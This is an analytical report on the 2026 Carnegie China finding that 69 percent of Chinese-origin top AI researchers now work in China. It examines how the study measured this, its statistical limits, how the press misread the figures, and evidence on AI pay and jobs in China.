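# Why more Chinese AI researchers are staying in China: the 2026 Carnegie China study and its explanations

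## What the Carnegie China study counted and what it found

In 2025, 69 percent of leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who took their first degree in China were working there, up from 57 percent in 2022. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published these figures on 23 September 2026 in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a survey of people with papers at one large research conference. In 2022 China already produced more leading AI researchers than any other country, but the United States employed the most. By 2025 China both produced and employed the most.

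Ma directs Carnegie China, an East Asia-based research centre with its office in Singapore, according to *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), a web page for a talk Ma gave to the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR). The centre is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Carnegie China's survey is the third in a series. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, ran the first two, on the 2019 and 2022 conferences, as the Global AI Talent Tracker.

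### Why a conference stands in for the field

No register of AI researchers exists, so the Talent Tracker identifies top researchers by whether their papers were accepted at the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2022, NeurIPS received 10,411 papers and accepted about a quarter, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. MacroPolo's analysts reasoned that researchers whose papers are accepted are the most likely to make breakthroughs. They preferred acceptance to citation counts because survey articles collect unusually many citations and groups of authors can raise their counts by citing one another. Citation-based studies also tend to credit China with a substantially larger share of world AI research than the conference measure does. Acceptance does not depend on attendance, so the sample includes authors who cannot get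 a visa for the meeting.

Ma and Yang kept using NeurIPS mainly so that they could compare 2025 with 2022. They call its authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, though they concede that the conference has grown in popularity. The label is generous, since NeurIPS more than doubled its accepted papers in three years and had 25,677 authors in 2025. The sample covers a broad upper tier of people who publish research, so it leaves out engineers who do not publish, however good they are.

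### From 25,677 authors to 10,280 career histories

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers for its 2025 meeting, which carry those 25,677 names. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to the conference and enter their own education and jobs. AI coding tools processed the entries, and people checked the results. For the 2022 round, MacroPolo's staff looked up authors one at a time on LinkedIn and personal websites, so their main sample had only 867 people.

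Carnegie China's sample consists of the 10,280 authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories are both known, or 40 percent of all authors, according to 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), the Korean newspaper report that gives the fullest raw counts. The sample is not random, because it leaves out the 15,397 authors without a complete record. If researchers at Chinese universities fill in their profiles more or less diligently than researchers at American ones, the shares shift accordingly, and a larger sample would not correct this. Requiring both histories probably also removes undergraduate co-authors and anyone who went straight from a first degree into industry.

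The study defines each author's country of origin as the country where they earned their undergraduate degree, and their place of work as the country of their current institution. A country's retention rate is the share of researchers originally from that country who work there.

A hypothetical author, Lin Yue, grew up in Chengdu, earned a bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University and a doctorate at the University of Illinois, and now works at a US office of the Chinese company Tencent. Her bachelor's degree makes her a Chinese-origin researcher, regardless of her citizenship or birthplace. Her graduate country is the United States because she earned her doctorate there. Her country of work is also the United States, because MacroPolo's rules base it on the researcher's location and put the employer's home country in a separate column. If she had listed two affiliations on her paper, MacroPolo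 would have used the one in her email address. In China's retention rate, she therefore counts as a Chinese-origin researcher who does not work in China.

The undergraduate degree is only a rough stand-in for where a researcher comes from. If Lin had left Chengdu at eighteen for a bachelor's degree in Michigan, she would count as a US-origin researcher, and her career would not affect China's rate. The 69 percent figure therefore leaves out Chinese students who go abroad for college. A Korean student who took a first degree in Beijing, however, would count as Chinese-origin. MacroPolo's rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Lin would count as retained if she had moved from Zhejiang to a university in Hong Kong.

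### Whether doctoral students count as workers

Suppose instead that Lin is still in the second year of her doctorate in Illinois. Under MacroPolo's rules, she would probably count as working in the United States. MacroPolo's staff recorded each author's current institution and country, and separately noted whether the author was still a graduate student. A student's current institution is a university, so the student counts toward that university's country unless students are later removed, and MacroPolo mentions no such step in its rules for the place-of-work totals. Writing about the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) described current affiliation as showing where authors "study or work today". Ma and Yang say they followed the method of the previous editions.

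"Working in China" therefore probably includes studying for a doctorate there. This affects how the headline should be read, because someone who goes from a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing to a doctorate there would then count as working in China without yet having had to decide where to take a job. There could be many such people, since doctoral students write a large part of the papers at conferences of this kind, and nine of the ten institutions with the most authors in the 2025 ranking are universities.

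### Why "graduates staying" is a loose description

The Talent Tracker starts with people who have just published a paper and traces them back to their first degree. It does not follow a graduating class, such as everyone who left Peking University in 2020, to see where each person went. The 69 percent figure is therefore not the share of a graduating class that stayed in China, although accounts of the study, including its authors' own, describe Chinese researchers as "staying." Graduates who went into banking, or who build models at a company that publishes nothing, are in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

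The share of Chinese-origin authors working in China can rise even if nobody changes their mind about where to work. For example, a conference might have 100 Chinese-origin authors one year, 57 of them in China and 43 abroad. If three years later all 100 are still where they were, and 39 newcomers from laboratories in China have had their first papers accepted, then 96 of 139 authors work in China, or 69 percent. The real change surely has more than one cause, but the rise from 57 to 69 percent does not by itself show that anyone's preferences changed.

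The 2025 figure also mixes recent decisions about where to work or study with old ones. A professor who returned to China in 2008 and a student who enrolled last autumn each count once. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out that many of those in the United States probably decided to go there years ago.

The 69 percent also includes researchers who left China and later returned. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) gives Yang Zhilin as an example of the trend. Yang, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Moonshot, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded the company. In the retention rate, an author with a Chinese first degree and a later career like Yang's counts the same as one who never left. If Lin resigns from Tencent's American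 office and joins a laboratory in Beijing, China's retention rate rises, even though Lin spent years away.

### The companion results

The table compares the main shares for the two years. The 2022 place-of-work figures come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, and the rest come from 헤럴드경제.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample: working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
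| Whole sample: working in the US | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Whole sample: first degree from China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Whole sample: first degree from the US | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Chinese-origin researchers: working in China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Chinese-origin researchers: working in the US | 31.8% | 21.2% |

In the last two rows, the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose by 12 points, while the share working in the United States fell by nearly 11. The share in third countries hardly moved, from about 12 percent to about 10, so most of the change between the two surveys was between China and the United States.

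About half of China's rise as a place of work came from higher retention, and the other half came from growth in the Chinese-origin share of the sample. If the retention rate had stayed at its 2022 level while that share grew as it did, China would still have employed roughly a third of the 2025 sample.

The 2022 retention rate is based on 1,460 Chinese-origin researchers. MacroPolo's main sample for that year included only 867 people of all origins, so Carnegie China must have drawn its 2022 baseline from a larger sample.

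Ma and Yang report that the share of researchers working in the United States who have a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points, even though the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work there fell by more than 10 points. The two shares have different denominators. In 2025, about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample worked in the United States. They made up about 36 percent of the 3,514 people working there, up from about 32 percent, and 21 percent of all 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers, a lower share than in 2022. Their share of the American workforce rose because the Chinese-origin group as a whole grew so much, and partly because researchers with American first degrees shrank as a share of the sample. IANS reported this result as a rise in the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States, which readers could easily take to mean that a larger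 share of Chinese-origin researchers now work there.

China's retention rate is still not especially high. The United States keeps 89 percent of its own researchers and South Korea 77 percent, compared with 69 percent for China and 60 percent for Europe. The European rate depends on which countries are included. MacroPolo's category includes 17 countries but not the United Kingdom, so if Carnegie China calculated the rate for the region as a whole, a researcher who moves from Paris to Zurich counts as staying, while one who moves to London counts as leaving. Far fewer researchers work in any of these other places than in the United States or China. Of the 10,280 researchers, 706 worked in Europe, 487 in South Korea, 312 in the United Kingdom and 271 in Singapore.

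### Net gain and net loss

For 2025, Ma and Yang also report a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a "net loss" of 1,729 for China. The counts in 헤럴드경제 show that these figures do not measure the difference between arrivals and departures during that year.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in the country | 5,903 | 1,369 |
| … and work there now | 4,056 | 1,214 |
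| … and work elsewhere ("outflow") | 1,847 | 155 |
| Work there with a first degree from elsewhere ("inflow") | 118 | 2,300 |
| All who work there | 4,174 | 3,514 |
| Net gain or loss | −1,729 | +2,145 |

The newspaper prints the outflows, the inflows, the totals at work and the Chinese-origin total; the other cells follow from these by addition and subtraction. In each column, the net figure is the number of people who work in the country minus the number who took a first degree there (3,514 minus 1,369 for the United States, and 4,174 minus 5,903 for China). The figures don't depend on when people moved, so Lin is one of China's 1,847 whether she left in 2025 or in 2005. They also cover only the people in the sample, so they don't show how many AI researchers either country has gained or lost overall.

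The 2025 sample is much larger than the earlier ones, so the trend shows up in shares of the sample but not in the raw net figures. In 2022 the United States employed 46.4 percent of the researchers and had educated 19.8 percent of them as undergraduates, a surplus of about 27 points. By 2025 the surplus had fallen to about 21 points, though the United States remained far ahead as an importer of researchers. China educated more of the researchers than it employed, and that deficit narrowed from about 19 points to about 17 over the same period. Slightly more than half of the 2,300 researchers in the United States who came from elsewhere are of Chinese origin.

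### What "30 to 1" compares

The study's most misread number is a ratio of 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Ma and Yang present it as the balance of "talent flows" between the two countries, which invites the misreading, but they explain the 2022 figure as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. Like the net figures, the ratio compares two groups by where they are now.

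Much of the press mistook the 30-to-1 ratio for a count of Chinese researchers returning home. The summary line of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a republished New York Times story, describes one researcher in China making "the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States. IANS reported that for every 30 such researchers, only one person made the "reverse move" from the United States to China. A reader would conclude that hardly any Chinese researchers go back.

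The ratio does not count returnees. When Lin leaves her American job for Beijing, she drops out of the group of 30 and joins the 4,056 Chinese-origin researchers working in China. She is never part of the "one", because her first degree is Chinese. A count of returnees would have to identify people with a Chinese first degree, a foreign graduate degree or job, and a current post in China. The career histories contain much of that information, but the count would be a separate calculation.

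If about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample work in the United States, then only about 42 US-origin researchers work in China, and the same calculation for 2022 gives about ten. These numbers are too small to give much weight to the change in the ratio from 46 to 30. Some of the 42 may also be Chinese citizens who went to the United States for college and then returned home, since the study codes such people as US-origin.

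Career histories show where people went but not why, so Ma and Yang offer their own judgement of why retention rose. They think one likely reason is that Chinese graduates can get jobs in China's booming AI industry more easily than before. They also think that tighter US visa restrictions, such as a 2020 order against students and researchers with links to China's military-civil fusion strategy, have made it harder for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering to come to the United States.

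## Three rounds of the survey and how far they can be compared

The rise from 57 to 69 percent continues an earlier and apparently steeper one. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited the data from the first Talent Tracker, which Sheehan had helped write. In 2019, 37 percent of the Chinese-origin researchers in that data were at Chinese institutions and 56 percent were studying or working at American ones. That fits an older MacroPolo analysis, covered in MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, which found that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade but that most lived abroad.

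| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Chinese-origin researchers: in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers: in the US | 56% | 32% | 21% |
| Chinese-origin researchers: elsewhere | 7% | 12% | 10% |

The retention rate rose by 20 points in the first three years and by 12 in the next three, so most of the increase came before 2022. It is less clear whether the trend slowed, because the share working abroad fell at almost the same proportional rate in both periods. It dropped by nearly a third, from 63 to 43 percent, and then by more than a quarter, from 43 to 31 percent.

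Carnegie China supplied the middle figure, 57 percent, in 2026, nearly four years after the 2022 conference it describes. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which covered the same conference, noted that more Chinese researchers were working in China's own industry but, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out, didn't give the share who had stayed. The series therefore combines one figure from MacroPolo's data with two from Carnegie China.

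### What each round sampled

MacroPolo chose papers at random for its two editions and looked up everyone who wrote them. Its sample had 175 papers with 675 authors in 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors in 2022. Carnegie China started with the full list of authors and kept the 10,280 whose histories were complete. A researcher with five accepted papers had five chances of entering MacroPolo's sample but appeared only once in Carnegie China's list, so the earlier rounds gave more weight to prolific researchers. Nobody has shown whether this raises or lowers the retention rate.

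The conference also grew, accepting four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. MacroPolo treats its authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers because the conference accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, but the same share of far more submissions includes many more people. If most of the additional papers came from laboratories in China, that alone would raise the retention rate.

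A narrower group would help to test this. In 2022 MacroPolo traced all 955 people who wrote the papers that the conference picked for oral presentation, so those results have no sampling error. But oral papers were the top 0.5 percent of submissions in 2019 and about the top 2 percent in 2022, so this group is even less comparable over time than the main sample.

### How much of the rise could be chance

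The margins of error here are this report's own calculations from the published sample sizes, not figures from MacroPolo or Carnegie China. For a sample of *n* independent people, of whom a share *p* work in China, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Chinese-origin researchers made up 47 percent of MacroPolo's 867 authors in 2022, or about 400 people. With *p* at 0.57, the margin is just under 5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 52 to 62 percent.

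That is too optimistic, because co-authors are not sampled independently. Suppose the draw picks a paper that Lin Yue, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, wrote in Illinois with three other Zhejiang graduates in the same laboratory. That one random choice adds four Chinese-origin researchers to the sample, all in the United States. A paper from a laboratory in Hangzhou might instead have added four in China.

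Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of Chinese-origin authors on a paper. ρ ranges from 0, if co-authors are no more likely than strangers to work in the same country, to 1, if they always do. If each paper has four such authors and ρ is 1, the margin doubles to nearly 10 points. The actual increase is smaller because many papers have authors in both countries.

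MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percent for its whole sample. The standard formula gives about that figure for 186 independent papers but only about 3 percent for 867 independent people, so MacroPolo's staff seem to have counted papers as the unit, which is the cautious choice. They warn that the margin is wider for subgroups.

The 2025 rate has a much smaller margin of error, about 1 point if the 5,903 people are treated as independent and a little over 2 points with the correction. The 2022 rate may also be more precise than MacroPolo's sample would allow, since the Korean newspaper's counts suggest it is based on 1,460 Chinese-origin researchers. The table gives the margin of error on each increase for both possible sizes of the 2022 group.

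| Rise in retention rate | Chinese-origin authors in 2022 | Margin if authors are independent | Margin if co-authors always share a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points, 2019 to 2022 | 400 | ±9 | ±17 |
| 20 points, 2019 to 2022 | 1,460 | ±7 | ±15 |
| 12 points, 2022 to 2025 | 400 | ±5 | ±10 |
| 12 points, 2022 to 2025 | 1,460 | ±3 | ±6 |

The 12-point rise does not disappear in any row. It could be as small as 2 points in the least favourable case, and it is at least 6 points with the larger 2022 group. The earlier rise also remains, though the 2019 sample is the smallest of the three. Sheehan and Zhuang found exactly 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in that sample. If they were 56 percent of the group, the whole group had only about 180 people.

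Whether the first rise was larger than the second is less certain. The difference between them is about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points even on the most favourable assumptions. The larger rise probably came before 2022, but any argument based on that timing relies on data from 180 people.

### The two versions of 2022

For the 2022 conference, MacroPolo reported that 42 percent of the researchers worked at American institutions and 28 percent at Chinese ones. The Carnegie Endowment study gives 46 and 27 percent for the same year. Ma and Yang say they kept to the earlier method, but they don't comment on the earlier figures, so readers can only infer why the numbers changed.

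One possible explanation is the treatment of students. If Carnegie China had excluded them, its count would have fallen more for China than for the United States. *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM, reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, against about 30 percent in the West. Removing students in those proportions from MacroPolo's 2022 data would raise the American share to about 46 percent, which fits Carnegie China's results, but would cut the Chinese share to about 22 percent, well below Carnegie China's 27 percent.

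Another is the difference between where people work and where their employers are based. Kaiming He, for example, studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he co-wrote a paper on deep neural networks that *Nature* ranks as this century's most cited, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese account of an article by Ma. Kaiming He was then working in China by location, but in the United States by his employer's headquarters.

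MacroPolo's rules placed people by location, and Ma and Yang describe their own figure as the share working in each country, so nothing in either account indicates a switch to counting by company headquarters. Such a switch would have counted American companies' laboratories in London, Zurich and Beijing as American, raising the American share and slightly lowering the Chinese share. Both shares did change in those directions.

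Missing records are a weaker explanation. Dropping authors without a full career history could have raised the American share if most of them worked outside the United States and China, but then China's share should have risen too.

The simplest explanation is that the two pairs of figures come from different samples. If the 1,460 Chinese-origin researchers were 46 percent of Carnegie China's 2022 sample, that sample had about 3,150 authors. MacroPolo's had fewer than 2,000, counting both its 867 main authors and its 955 oral presenters. A new, larger sample could easily differ from MacroPolo's by 4 points, since MacroPolo's had a margin of error of 7 points.

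The 2022 retention rate barely depends on which version is right. In MacroPolo's published figures, 28 percent of all researchers worked in China and 47 percent were of Chinese origin, so at most 60 percent of the Chinese-origin group can have worked there. The true figure is a little lower because some people working in China took their first degree elsewhere. Dividing the same two shares gives 38 percent for 2019, when the actual rate was 37, and 71 percent for 2025, when it was 69. A similar gap in 2022 would put the rate at about 58 or 59 percent, close to Carnegie's 57.

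The 4-point rise in the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the United States, by contrast, depends heavily on the baseline. The rise is measured from about 32 percent in 2022, but Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives MacroPolo's figure for that year as 38 percent. That agrees with MacroPolo's statement that Americans and Chinese together made up 75 percent of the researchers at American institutions. Measured from 38 percent, the share fell by 2 points. Both changes are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the safest reading is that the share has been around a third since 2022.

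### From hand searches to AI-assisted coding

The switch from MacroPolo's hand searches to AI-assisted processing of OpenReview profiles could introduce two kinds of error, one potentially more serious than the other.

Software can put a person in the wrong country, but such errors would have to be very common to produce the rise by themselves. If the true rate had stayed at 57 percent, the tools would have had to count more than a quarter of the Chinese-origin researchers abroad as being in China, without making the reverse mistake, to produce a rate of 69 percent. Random errors would instead pull the measured rate down toward 50 percent.

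*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) provides an example of a full check on such coding. It uses the addresses on scientists' papers to infer whether 528,434 people with American doctorates have left the country. Its researchers compared the results with the job histories that 63,697 of the graduates had entered on ORCID, a registry of scientists. They measured precision (the share of people marked as leavers who had really left) and recall (the share of real leavers the method found). Accuracy differed between ethnic groups and was higher where more people moved. Human checking of AI-coded entries is useful, but a table of error rates by country of origin would show whether the coding is more or less reliable for the Chinese-origin group than for the rest.

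The other risk is that a new source finds different people. If researchers in China were harder to trace on LinkedIn than those in America, the hand searches would have missed more of them, and a move to OpenReview would raise the measured share in China even if no one had moved. For example, if the hand searches found researchers in China only 80 percent as often as those abroad, a measured rate of 57 percent would correspond to a true rate of 62 percent, and 5 of the 12 points would come from the change of source.

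The two versions of the 2022 figure nearly match, which is somewhat reassuring. The 37 percent for 2019 and the implied 58 or 59 percent for 2022 both come entirely from hand-coded data, so the rise between those years does not depend on the new tools. If Carnegie China built its 2022 baseline from OpenReview records, the rise from 2022 to 2025 also compares data from the same kind of source, and the agreement between the two 2022 versions suggests that the source makes little difference. If it used hand-coded records for 2022, the source changed between 2022 and 2025, and a 5-point error remains possible.

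### Hong Kong

The survey counts Hong Kong as part of China. Hong Kong has its own immigration system, and its universities recruit internationally, so people who use the retention rate to judge how attractive mainland universities and companies are may want to exclude researchers in Hong Kong.

Excluding Hong Kong could noticeably lower the retention rate. Every 100 of the 4,056 retained researchers who are in Hong Kong would lower a mainland-only rate by 1.7 points, so 400 would bring it down from 69 to about 62 percent. The effect on the trend is probably smaller, because the rule has been the same throughout. Including Hong Kong would inflate the rise only if its share of the group grew, which is possible but would need a separate count to establish.

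### The Economist's separate count

*The Economist* analyzed the 2025 conference six months before Carnegie China published its study. It traced almost 4,000 researchers from a random sample of 600 papers, a method closer to MacroPolo's original design than Carnegie China's is. It found that 51 percent had started out in China, compared with 29 percent in 2019. City AM reports that nearly 70 percent of those with a Chinese first degree had stayed in the country, almost the same rate as Carnegie China found.

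The journalists' sample of papers was random, so it also gives some evidence about the 15,397 authors whom Carnegie China excluded because their records were incomplete. If those authors were much more likely to be abroad than the ones it included, the sample should have shown a clearly lower retention rate, but it did not. This assumes that the journalists traced most of the authors in their sample.

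*The Economist* puts the share of researchers China produces at 51 percent, while Carnegie puts it at 57. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin of error is only about 4 points even if each of the 600 papers counts as a single observation. Carnegie's requirement of a complete profile may favour researchers with Chinese degrees, or the difference may come from prolific authors, who count for more in a sample of papers. *The Economist*'s sample has almost 7 authors per paper, while Carnegie's list has 4.4 names per paper, so many people must have signed more than one. A sample with too many Chinese-origin researchers would overstate China's share of the world's talent, but it would not necessarily distort the share of that group who work in China.

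The comparison with 2019 is less precise. City AM reports that the share remaining in China had more than doubled since 2019, which would put the earlier rate below 35 percent, while Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 37 percent. The 2019 sample was so small that this difference means little.

*The Economist* also counted first authors, who are listed first on a paper and have usually done most of the work. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reprints the totals, with 2,152 first authors working in China and 1,810 in the United States. Each paper has only one first author, so clusters of co-authors cannot distort the result. However, first authors are often doctoral students, so the count may be skewed toward countries that have many of them. The count covers where people work but not where they took their first degree, so it does not directly measure retention.

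China leads the United States by 19 percent in that count, the same as in Carnegie's sample, but both countries' shares are lower. China's 2,152 papers are 37 percent of those accepted, compared with 41 percent of the researchers in Carnegie's sample. The United States' 1,810 papers are 31 percent, compared with 34 percent of Carnegie's researchers.

Two teams using different methods both found a rate of about 69 percent for 2025, making it the best-established number in the series, provided that "China" includes Hong Kong and, probably, that "working" includes studying. Most of the remaining doubt about the size of the rise comes from the earlier rounds. Even if hand searches understated the 2022 rate by 5 points, the rate would still have risen by about 7 points by 2025. The evidence for a rise is solid in both periods, with a rough estimate of 20 points for the first and a good central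 estimate of 12 for the second.

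## The explanation that China now offers good AI careers

Ma suggests in the Carnegie Endowment study that AI jobs in China are now easier to find. Ma has also called the country's AI industry "formidable" and its pay "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, The News International reported. Ma gave as examples DeepSeek and Moonshot, two young companies that build large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

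Sheehan and Zhuang emphasize the work more than the pay. They argue that five or ten years ago, researchers had few places in China to work at the forefront of the field. Chinese companies and universities have since caught up in research and in training frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Researchers can now do that work without moving "halfway across the world and operating in a second language." Sheehan and Zhuang were writing about people already abroad, but the argument applies at least as well to those who have not yet left.

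At the 2025 conference, a Chinese student at Princeton gave Nikkei Asia much the same reason for considering a job at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The student had also thought about working at American companies' labs in Beijing, but had heard a rumour that staff there could not use the same cloud services as colleagues in the United States. If that was true, the student said, it made more sense to join a Chinese company straight away.

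The claim about the work and the claim about the pay need separate evidence, and the evidence about the work is better.

### Frontier work in China

Ma and Yang write that every few months an American company releases a new frontier model, and a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) follows close behind. In late 2026 the best American models are only months ahead, so researchers in Beijing and Hangzhou are working on much the same problems as researchers in San Francisco.

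Chinese AI employers hire for different kinds of work. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined openings at DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on language models and products built on them. ByteDance and Alibaba also hire for robotics, wearable devices and scientific research, so graduates who wrote their theses on proteins or robot arms can apply there too. About 93 percent of the postings with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai.

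In their job postings, the Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of previous work, while OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind asked for 5.5. Part of the gap comes from campus recruitment, which makes up nearly 20 percent of the Chinese companies' engineering openings. The analysts counted these openings as requiring no experience. Among postings that state a figure, the Chinese average is 3.4 years, still two years below the American one. This is good evidence that someone finishing a doctorate can get into a leading laboratory more easily in China than in the United States. The data come from a single day in June 2026, so they can't show whether the difference has grown since 2022.

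University laboratories supply researchers to these companies and also compete with them for talent. A well-known language-processing laboratory at Tsinghua University published the destinations of its 14 graduates in June 2026, according to the China Newsweek article *毕业年薪百万，大厂抢人大战* (杨, 2026). Four joined ByteDance, three joined companies the laboratory had helped start, and one joined DeepSeek. The other six stayed in research at universities or institutes.

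Students can also do company research before they graduate. Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University, told 彭 (2026, *一批北大和清华博士，从字节和腾讯拿到数百万年薪*) that ByteDance gives some university projects computing power and that many of its interns have important roles, some in training models. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* says that the rise of Tsinghua and Peking University in world rankings has made study abroad seem less necessary. The Hoover Institution found that over half of DeepSeek's researchers have never had an affiliation outside China, so experience abroad is not required for a job there.

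### How companies recruit new doctorates

In the past two years or so, the largest Chinese technology companies have set up schemes for young researchers. ByteDance has Top Seed, Tencent has Qingyun, Alibaba has Ali Star, and the online retailer JD.com has its own. The schemes are open to undergraduates and master's students as well as doctoral students, but they are small. 彭 reports, for example, that Top Seed planned to take about 30 new PhDs in 2026.

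Companies try to recruit students before they graduate. Liu Zhiyuan, a professor who helps lead the Tsinghua laboratory, told Yang that companies contact students as soon as they publish a paper, and that one recruiter suggested students give up their degrees and start work at once. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, invited students from the laboratory to dinner at his home and discussed the details of their papers with them.

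Zhou Tianming, a 24-year-old doctoral student who works on video generation, applied to more than 30 company dinners at a computer-vision conference in Colorado in June 2026. Zhou got into ten and went to three, hosted by Alibaba, MiniMax and the American chipmaker Intel. At an earlier dinner in Singapore, Zhou and a Tencent researcher had discussed one of Zhou's papers. Some months later, the same researcher interviewed Zhou for a Qingyun internship.

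Pay has risen quickly for students in fields that are in demand, as Zhou's internships show. In 2024 Zhou earned about 350 yuan a day working on self-driving cars. Zhou moved to language models in 2025 and earned 1,000 yuan a day, and an internship in the second half of 2026 will pay 2,000. Some of that increase comes from changing fields and gaining experience, so it overstates how much pay has risen for the same work.

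The highest full-time offers have risen about as steeply. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited by 杨, Top Seed paid new graduates about 1.5 million yuan a year in 2024, between 3 and 5 million in 2025, and more than 6 million for some core jobs in 2026. The last figure is roughly $900,000 at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Liu gives the same amount for the laboratory's new PhD hires in language models.

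Other figures are less reliable. A pay scale leaked online puts compensation under Tencent's Qingyun scheme at 1 to 3 million yuan or more. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, repeats a headhunter's estimate that new PhD graduates from famous universities typically get 2 to 3 million yuan, and 8 or 9 million at the very top, but warns that no company has confirmed the largest reported offers. Many of these packages also include shares and options, which may be worth less than the employer assumes.

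English-language reports have overstated the sums. Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* converted "several million" yuan into "millions of US dollars", which is nearly seven times too much. ByteDance increased its budget for pay rises by 150 percent from the year before, and its budget for bonuses by 35 percent, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms Bytedance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150% pay increases* suggests that salaries themselves rose by 150 percent.

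Companies pay this much because mistakes in training are expensive. Yang Ling, a former member of the Top Seed scheme, told 彭 that one experiment can cost from several million to tens of millions of yuan, so a researcher who prevents a few failed runs saves enough to cover a large salary. This applies only to companies that train large models. A recruiter in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimates that only about a dozen companies in China can sustain heavy spending on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

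Those companies hire staff from one another. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's main model group, within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Chip companies are giving employees shares to keep them from leaving. *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chip designer Cambricon has granted shares to 85 percent of its workforce. Most of this competition is between Chinese employers, but it also makes going abroad less attractive, because researchers who leave give up a larger salary at home.

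The Chinese government also pays researchers to come back. The Qiming Plan, a government talent scheme, offers more than 700,000 yuan a year, along with research grants and help with housing, according to *The Economist*. That is well below a Top Seed salary, so the government's money is probably not the deciding factor for researchers whom ByteDance wants to hire.

### What ordinary AI jobs pay

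A scheme with 30 places can't change the retention rate much in a sample with 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers. If better jobs are keeping people in China, most of those jobs must be more ordinary than the ones in the scheme.

Newly posted AI jobs on Maimai, a Chinese networking and recruitment site, paid an average of 63,160 yuan a month in the first seven months of 2026 (财新网, *脉脉：前7月新经济行业新发AI岗位数量增长790% 平均月薪63160元*, 2026). This was only 2.74 percent more than a year earlier (紫牛新闻, *月薪最高20万，脉脉上线AI人才节*, 2026), while the number of such postings rose by 789 percent over the same period (赵, *脉脉报告揭AI人才争夺战*, 2026).

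Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. If employers wanted nine times as many AI workers, they would have had to raise pay by much more than 3 percent. Caixin Global's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) reported that Maimai's AI postings had already risen by 544 percent in the first ten months of 2025, so the two increases together would mean an implausible rise of more than fiftyfold in about two years. Employers have probably relabelled many existing jobs as AI jobs. Only a quarter of the 2026 postings were for the underlying technology, while 61 percent were for building applications and the rest were for using AI in business. The shift toward applications may also hide some increase in pay for researchers, because it changes which jobs are included in the average.

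Other counts show a much weaker market. Zhaopin, a rival recruitment site, found that AI hiring rose by 11 percent in the third quarter of 2025. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* found that AI postings in mainland China boomed in 2021 and 2022, fell sharply in 2023, and recovered only slightly in 2025. By PwC's count, China's retention rate rose by 12 points during a poor period for AI hiring. This weakens the jobs explanation but doesn't refute it, since most AI postings are for work that a NeurIPS author would never apply for.

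Competition for ordinary jobs has also grown. In 2025, applications on Maimai rose faster than postings, and for the first time the site had more applicants than AI jobs. Specialists face much less competition. In spring 2026 there were about four openings for every engineer who could work on high-performance computing, according to Maimai figures that 杨 cites.

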